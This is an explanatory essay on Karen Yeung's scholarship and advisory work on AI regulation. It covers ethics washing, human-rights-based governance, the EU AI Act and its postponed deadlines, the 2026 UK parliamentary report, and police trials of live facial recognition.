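A common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, such as a nurse who can override the software's score. But a nurse who overrides it takes the blame if the patient gets worse, so accepting the score may feel safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

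Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The startled pilots faced many alarms and confusing readings, and made a series of mistakes. News coverage emphasised their errors and largely overlooked how automation had contributed to them.

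Interactions between separate systems are harder still to deal with. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices plunged for about five minutes and then recovered, for no apparent reason. Each trading program might have passed its own tests. Yeung suggests that governments consider a precautionary approach where such interactions could be catastrophic, including bans on some applications. She offers this as an idea for further discussion. It would be difficult to apply because regulators would have to identify dangerous combinations before they failed.

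### The case against relying on voluntary ethics

Technology companies often respond to public concern by publishing ethical principles. Yeung welcomes these codes as an admission that AI can do harm, but she does not think people can rely on them. The codes set out duties for the future and usually do not address who will compensate victims. Companies write them without systematic public involvement, and no outside body can punish a breach. Critics call this "ethics washing", the use of voluntary commitments to look responsible or to prevent binding laws.

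Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) gives the example of Google, whose AI principles did not stop Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Amnesty credits pressure from employees and human rights groups with stopping it. The principles could not have prevented the project, which began before Google published them, but they did not lead Google to abandon it either.

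Yeung also helped write ethical guidance as a member of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In its April 2019 guidelines, the group said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but it dealt only with the last two. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, publicly called the result ethics washing. Yeung's study cites Metzinger when it criticises company codes, but it also draws on the group's guidelines, for example to distinguish forms of human oversight.

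Yeung and her Birmingham colleagues Howes and Pogrebna set out an alternative in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2019), which became a chapter of an Oxford handbook in 2020. They argue that human rights should be the core of AI ethics. They say many ethics codes contain principles "plucked out of the air", whereas human rights are part of a developed theory of how a democracy should treat people. Codes also seldom explain what to do when fairness conflicts with privacy or accuracy, while human rights law has courts and a method for settling conflicts. For instance, a state may restrict free expression to protect someone's privacy only if the law provides for the restriction and it goes no further than necessary.

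Their proposal has four principles:

- Design and deliberation: developers consider human rights from the start and consult the people whom the system will affect.
- Assessment, testing and evaluation: developers check that the system respects rights, both before release and while it is in use.
- Independent oversight, investigation and sanction: an outside authority with legal powers verifies these checks and punishes violations.
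- Traceability, evidence and proof: developers keep records that allow others to examine how they built the system and how it behaved.

If these principles had applied to Ana's hospital, someone would probably have compared the scores of patients with and without interpreters before the software went into use. It is harder to test whether software respects other rights. Yeung and colleagues want to adapt methods that engineers use to make systems safe, and they acknowledge that this will take much more research.

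### Do human rights cover enough?

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that ethics and human rights have complementary roles and that neither can replace the other. Ben Wagner, whose work on ethics washing Yeung cites, told Canadian parliamentarians that organisations should either "do human rights and governance" or take ethics seriously. According to openparliament.ca, his conditions for taking ethics seriously include outside participation and oversight. Yeung objects to codes without enforcement, so much of her criticism would not apply to an ethical code that met these conditions. She and her co-authors also accept that human rights cannot answer every ethical concern about AI.

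In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha rejects the complaints that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract to guide AI. The complaint about abstraction is fairly easy to answer, because decades of judgments have given the Convention's broad wording a more definite meaning. The complaint about individualism is more serious, and Yeung partly concedes it.

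Courts are better at remedying serious harm to a few people than slight harm to many, who may each have too little at stake to sue. People may also individually give up their privacy in return for free services, without considering the combined effect. And some losses may not violate anyone's rights. Yeung gives the example of a proposed right to meaningful human contact, which might help one patient but could not stop a society from becoming less humane.

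Yeung suggests that governments consider collective complaints, a new human rights convention for the digital age and a "global observatory" to track cumulative effects. Collective complaints would help where many people have each suffered a small violation, but would do little about gradual social change that violates nobody's rights. The observatory seems more useful for that, although it could only watch and report.

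### The 2019 declaration on manipulation

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers addressed one such collective worry before Yeung's study was complete. On 13 February 2019, it adopted a non-binding declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, warning that personalised and subconscious persuasion could weaken people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. The Committee encouraged member states to consider protections beyond data protection law and to hold public debates about where acceptable persuasion ends.

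It is reasonable to infer that Yeung personally influenced the declaration, because her expert committee helped to prepare it and its concern closely resembles her earlier account of hypernudging. But there is no direct evidence of her influence. The concern could also have come from the twelve other committee members, or from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had recently made political targeting a public issue.

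The use of her study is better documented. Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019) reports that a senior Council of Europe official introduced it as a background paper at the Internet Governance Forum that November. In September 2019, the month the final study appeared, the Council of Europe had appointed a committee to examine a legal framework for AI, so the timing does little to show whether the study influenced that decision.

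### The parliamentary report of September 2026

Yeung later advised British legislators on many of the same questions. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry in July 2025 and appointed her as its Special Adviser. It held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September. Its acknowledgement thanks her for "advice and guidance" without specifying which of the committee's conclusions she shaped.

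The committee found that British law mostly applies once an organisation puts AI to use. Powerful developers can therefore pass liability on to customers who know less about the system and are in a worse position to prevent harm. According to the committee's own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a new law should do the following:

- require everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk
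- prohibit some uses outright, possibly including subliminal techniques and some uses of profiling or biometric data, after public consultation on the details
- require prior approval for other high-risk systems
- create a single independent regulator that can set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

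Yeung had listed prohibitions, prior approval and stronger independent regulators among the options for governments to consider in her 2019 study. The committee's main principle differs slightly from hers. It would give responsibility to those best able to prevent harm, whereas reciprocity gives it to those who benefit. The committee's version is more helpful in a case like Ana's. The developer is best placed to find the bias in the training records, and the hospital is best placed to notice that some patients wait longer, so each would have a duty suited to what it can do. The committee is less specific about historic responsibility in its summary, where it calls for routes to redress but does not choose between negligence, strict liability and insurance.

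A single regulator would also need money. At least 13 British regulators already deal with some aspect of AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators told MPs that new legal powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation.

The government has focused on AI's economic benefits, although the committee credits it with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The government had promised its own bill, but a witness told the committee in October 2025 that ministers expected it to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government's reply to the report was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that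 the government had still not responded.

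## Legally trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act

The EU expert group's ethics guidelines had not addressed the law. The European Commission did so in April 2021, when it proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act. Yeung and six colleagues responded in detail that August in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021). Nathalie Smuha, its first author, had coordinated the expert group.

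### What makes AI legally trustworthy

A system can comply with every law in force and still not deserve trust, because the law may be weak or may not cover it. If compliance were enough, a government could make any system trustworthy by repealing the rules that system breaks. Smuha and colleagues therefore require both that the legal framework around AI promote fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and that the system itself not damage them.

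They call these three values the pillars of legally trustworthy AI, and give the law a function under each:

- Fundamental rights: the law must prevent the gravest harms and wrongs, and make the right people responsible for those that occur.
- The rule of law: it must enforce rights and duties effectively, through rules that are clear and consistent with one another.
- Democracy: it must give the public information about AI, a say in the rules and ways to hold decision-makers to account.

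Suppose a city buys software to decide which of its 10,000 benefit claimants no longer qualify, and the software wrongly cuts off 200 of them. The law should settle whether the supplier or the city is responsible for the mistake. Those claimants need an authority or court that can restore their money. Residents should also have been able to learn about the software and object to it before the city relied on it.

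Smuha and colleagues expect a good legal framework to keep harmful systems out or allow them only with precautions. That is a little optimistic, since companies and police forces sometimes break good laws, so it is worth checking the systems as well as the law.

### Three failings of the 2021 proposal

The response welcomed much of the Commission's proposal, including binding rules, public enforcement, bans on some uses of AI and a European database of high-risk systems. But it found a serious failing under each pillar.

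Under human rights law, whoever interferes with a right has to show that the interference is lawful and proportionate, and a court or similar independent body decides whether they have. The proposal instead required suppliers to manage "risks" to rights and to judge for themselves whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In the benefits example, the company selling the software would decide whether 200 wrongful refusals were tolerable. Smuha and colleagues objected that this turned rights into interests that a supplier could trade off against innovation.

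The proposal fell short on the rule of law because it let most suppliers certify their own systems and gave the people affected no right to complain, contest a decision or seek redress. It also fell short on democracy, because the public had no say in the technical standards, in later changes to the list of high-risk uses, or in how much risk was acceptable.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford had similar concerns. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, they criticised the proposal for letting developers determine whether AI is trustworthy and suggested putting lay people on the boards that assess its risks.

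### What the EU adopted

The Act became law in 2024. It bans some practices, such as manipulating people to circumvent their free will and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet. High-risk systems are lawful but must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These systems include AI in products that other safety laws cover, and listed uses in eight areas, such as policing, hiring, education and public benefits.

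The Act sets separate documentation and copyright rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and adds duties for models that pose "systemic" risks. It requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and places no new obligations on any other AI.

The Act met some of the demands in the 2021 response:

| What the response wanted | What the Act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
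| A ban on emotion recognition | A ban at work and in education; elsewhere it is high-risk | Partly adopted |
| A way to complain | Anyone may complain to a national supervisory authority | Adopted, but without a right to compensation |
| Information that helps people contest decisions | A right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with serious effects, subject to exceptions | Partly adopted |
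| Strict, independent tests of any interference with rights | A fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and private providers of public services carry out themselves | Partly adopted |
| More independent checks before release | Among the listed uses, a requirement only for certain biometric systems | Mostly refused |

The European Parliament pressed for remedies and impact assessments in 2023, as did many other critics, so it is unclear how much the response contributed. The final Act is weaker than the proposal in one respect. A supplier whose system is on the high-risk list can now avoid the requirements by deciding that the system poses no significant risk, although it must document its reasons and register the system.

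### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Together with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
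| August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Disclosure rules for chatbots and synthetic content; the start of enforcement for the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; a duty to mark the output of generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as policing, hiring and benefits |
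| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

The Act would therefore give the people in the benefits example little help today. If the city started using its software before December 2027 and did not significantly change the design, it and the supplier would have until August 2030 to comply. The fundamental rights impact assessment has also been postponed. The right to an explanation is still on schedule, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because the rules that define those systems are on hold, it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet.

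### "Motherhood and apple pie"

After the EU adopted the Act, Smuha and Yeung assessed it in the chapter *The European Union’s AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025), whose subtitle uses an American expression for things that nobody opposes. They credit the EU with recognising that AI needs binding law, but conclude that the Act's principles will probably remain "primarily aspirational" because of how the EU plans to enforce them. Yeung was the main author of the part on enforcement.

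Yeung argues that the AI Act, like the GDPR, is a form of meta-regulation, which relies on companies' own compliance systems. The two laws differ in who explains their vague wording. Public data protection authorities publish guidance on the GDPR, usually after asking for comments on a draft. The Commission can issue guidelines on the AI Act too, but Yeung expects suppliers to rely mainly on technical standards, which private bodies write.

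Most suppliers of systems for the listed uses can assess their own product, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that allows its sale across the EU, and enter it in the public register. No official inspects the system before it goes on sale. A national authority may evaluate it later, but only with sufficient reason to think it presents a risk.

One of Yeung's two examples of what can go wrong comes from a study by Larson and Jordan. It compared toy recalls over two years in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, and the United States, which requires independent checks. Recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. This is suggestive, but recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for dangerous toys.

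Her other example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them. A reputable German certifier had approved the implants because it was required to audit PIP's quality management system but not to inspect the implants.

The PIP scandal also complicates the 2021 demand for more independent checks. An outside certifier who reads only the paperwork may miss the same defects as a company that certifies itself. A useful check of the benefits software would involve running it on real past claims and counting the mistakes.

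### How a technical standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, once officially referenced, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with EU law. For the AI Act, the process runs as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that turn the Act's requirements into technical detail.
2. Experts on their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, draft the text.
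3. National standards bodies review the draft and negotiate a final version.
4. The Commission decides whether the standard satisfies the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a supplier who follows the standard complies with the matching requirements.

Others can challenge the presumption, but they have to prove that the supplier broke the law. Suppliers may also interpret the Act for themselves instead of following the standards, but they risk a large penalty if they get it wrong. Yeung therefore expects most suppliers to follow the standards, which would in practice determine how much protection people get.

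Yeung took part in JTC 21 on behalf of European equality bodies. Green's article for Yeung's university, *Protecting the public from ‘lawless AI’*, reports her view that industry dominates the committee's work. The experts are volunteers, and mainly the large technology companies can afford to send them. Trade unions and other civil society groups may attend but often cannot vote.

The chapter adds that most members of such committees are engineers and computer scientists, who rarely know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. CENELEC's rules require "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". Yeung doubts that anyone can write such a test for a fundamental right, because whether an interference is justified depends on the right, the place and the reason for the interference.

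That seems too pessimistic about some rights and correct about others. A standard could require the benefits supplier to report separately how often its software wrongly rejects men and women, which would help reveal discrimination. But no error rate can show whether the city was entitled to search claimants' bank records.

### The case for product-safety law

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professor Margot Kaminski (2026) also sees the Act as product-safety law at its core. This approach has practical advantages. Malik and Solaiman (2025) point out in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* that it lets the EU build on existing regulatory structures, although the Act may inherit their weaknesses. Companies also know their own systems better than an inspector does, and a small firm may find it much easier to follow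 a detailed standard than to work out what an "acceptable" risk to rights means.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson advised on the Act from its earliest stages. The chapter quotes her warning that technical standards for software are "ripe for regulatory capture". But in *From Definition to Regulation*, Bryson (2025) defends the Act as "a rock-solid piece of legislation" that came from a legitimate process. These views are compatible, because a law can be worth having even if industry has too much influence over its details.

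The EU was also limited by its treaties, which allow it to legislate only where they give it power. It based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise national rules for the single market. Smuha and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this might rule out some of their amendments, and asked the Commission to put those into another law. Their complaint that the Act puts the market first is therefore partly a complaint about the treaties. But this does not excuse all of the Act's weaknesses. The EU already requires independent checks for some products under the same kind of market law, so it could have required them for more AI systems.

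The recent postponement gives each side an argument. The EU justified it partly by the late arrival of standards, saying that companies faced higher costs without them, which is evidence that standards are useful. But the postponement also supports Yeung's claim about where power lies, since delays in private committees helped to hold up legal duties by 16 months. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

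### Police trials of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is a good test of legal trustworthiness because it affects everyone who walks past a camera. The software measures each face and compares it with a watchlist, usually of people the police want to find. If the face is similar enough to one on the list, the software alerts an officer. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025), Yeung and Li compared trials in four places.

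London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019 in which they looked for people who were actually wanted. The cameras scanned about 18,260 faces, and officers approached people after 27 alerts. Ten of those alerts were correct, and the police made nine arrests. At first, passers-by could not avoid the cameras. Yeung and Li question whether "trial" is the right word for an exercise that can end in arrest.

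South Wales Police held 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, at events including football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Some watchlist photographs were poor-quality images from social media. The researchers who evaluated the trials could not measure any effect on crime prevention.

The Berlin and Nice trials relied on volunteers. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, 312 people joined the first phase for a €25 gift card, but the organisers did not tell them that their transmitters also recorded speed and temperature. In Nice, the police tested the software for three days at the 2019 carnival. Only eight volunteers supplied photographs for checking identities, but the city declared the trial a success.

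Yeung and Li propose that anyone who tests AI in public should meet three conditions:

- Epistemic responsibility: say in advance what the test is for, what evidence it will collect and what would count as success.
- Ethical responsibility: protect people from harm, which usually means getting their informed consent.
- Legal responsibility: have a lawful basis for the test, and respect rights such as privacy and equality.

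They also separate whether the software matches faces accurately from whether it helps the police catch people, two questions that the trials tended to confuse. Accurate software may not help, because officers still have to find the right person in a crowd and act lawfully. The trial in Nice used eight volunteers, so it could show very little about either question.

The conditions can conflict. A test on willing volunteers is easier to justify but may reveal little about how a system performs on a crowded street, where the police cannot ask everyone for consent. Realistic tests therefore have to rely mainly on the law and independent approval to protect people. The AI Act partly provides this protection for systems on its high-risk list, because an authority must approve a plan before developers test them in the real world. Yeung and Li welcome the rule, but it leaves the Commission to decide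 what a plan must contain.

### The Bridges ruling

Ed Bridges, a privacy campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the South Wales trials with the support of the human rights group Liberty. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, on three grounds:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
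- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it failed to recognise this problem.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

The court rejected his argument that using the cameras was disproportionate, and it did not find that the software was biased. Green's article says that scanning every passer-by was itself a violation of privacy, which goes further than the judgment. The ruling left the police free to keep using the cameras if they had clearer rules and made proper checks.

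In the terms of the 2021 response, the ruling mostly concerns the rule of law. People could not tell from the published rules who might end up on a watchlist, and the police had not made the checks the law required. In *The use of live FRT by British police* (2024), Yeung argued that police in England and Wales still lacked a clear legal basis for using the technology, which made Britain an outlier among democracies.

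The AI Act does not bind British police, but it shows what a more specific law looks like. Police in the EU may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find people suspected or convicted of certain serious crimes. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Smuha and Yeung fear that even these exceptions will encourage governments to install cameras whose use will later expand.

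### "Rule of law gaslighting" and the police case

Yeung accuses some public bodies of "rule of law gaslighting", claiming to comply with legal safeguards while essentially ignoring them. Green gives the example of Essex Police. A privacy group found that the force's equality assessment cited test results on mistaken matches for a different system than the one it was using. If so, the assessment contained almost no evidence of whether the force's own cameras treated people equally. But "gaslighting" suggests an intention to mislead, and carelessness could also explain these facts.

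The police have a stronger case for live facial recognition now than they did during the trials. Asress Gikay, who teaches AI law at Brunel University, relies on the Metropolitan Police's own annual report to argue that the technology has proved effective at catching suspects and people wanted by the courts (Gikay, 2026). The force credits it with 2,100 arrests, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the cameras captured more than 3 million faces in 2025 and gave only 12 false alerts.

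That is about 1 false alert for every 250,000 faces, compared with roughly 1 in 1,100 in the London trials (17 in 18,260). The comparison is rough because the trial figure counts only alerts that officers acted on. The police also cite the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the settings the police use.

These figures remove much of the worry about mistaken identity, at least in London. They do not show how many of the arrests the police would have made anyway, and they have no bearing on who should be on a watchlist. Even perfectly accurate cameras would scan millions of people the police have no reason to suspect.

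In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police won a legal challenge to its use of live facial recognition. The ruling makes it harder to call police use in general lawless, but it does not improve Essex's assessment. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the government was consulting on guidance about how forces may use the cameras, and that the Information Commissioner's Office also wanted clearer rules. Guidance could settle who goes on a watchlist and where the cameras may operate, but it would provide less democratic control than a statute if ministers could rewrite it without a vote in Parliament.
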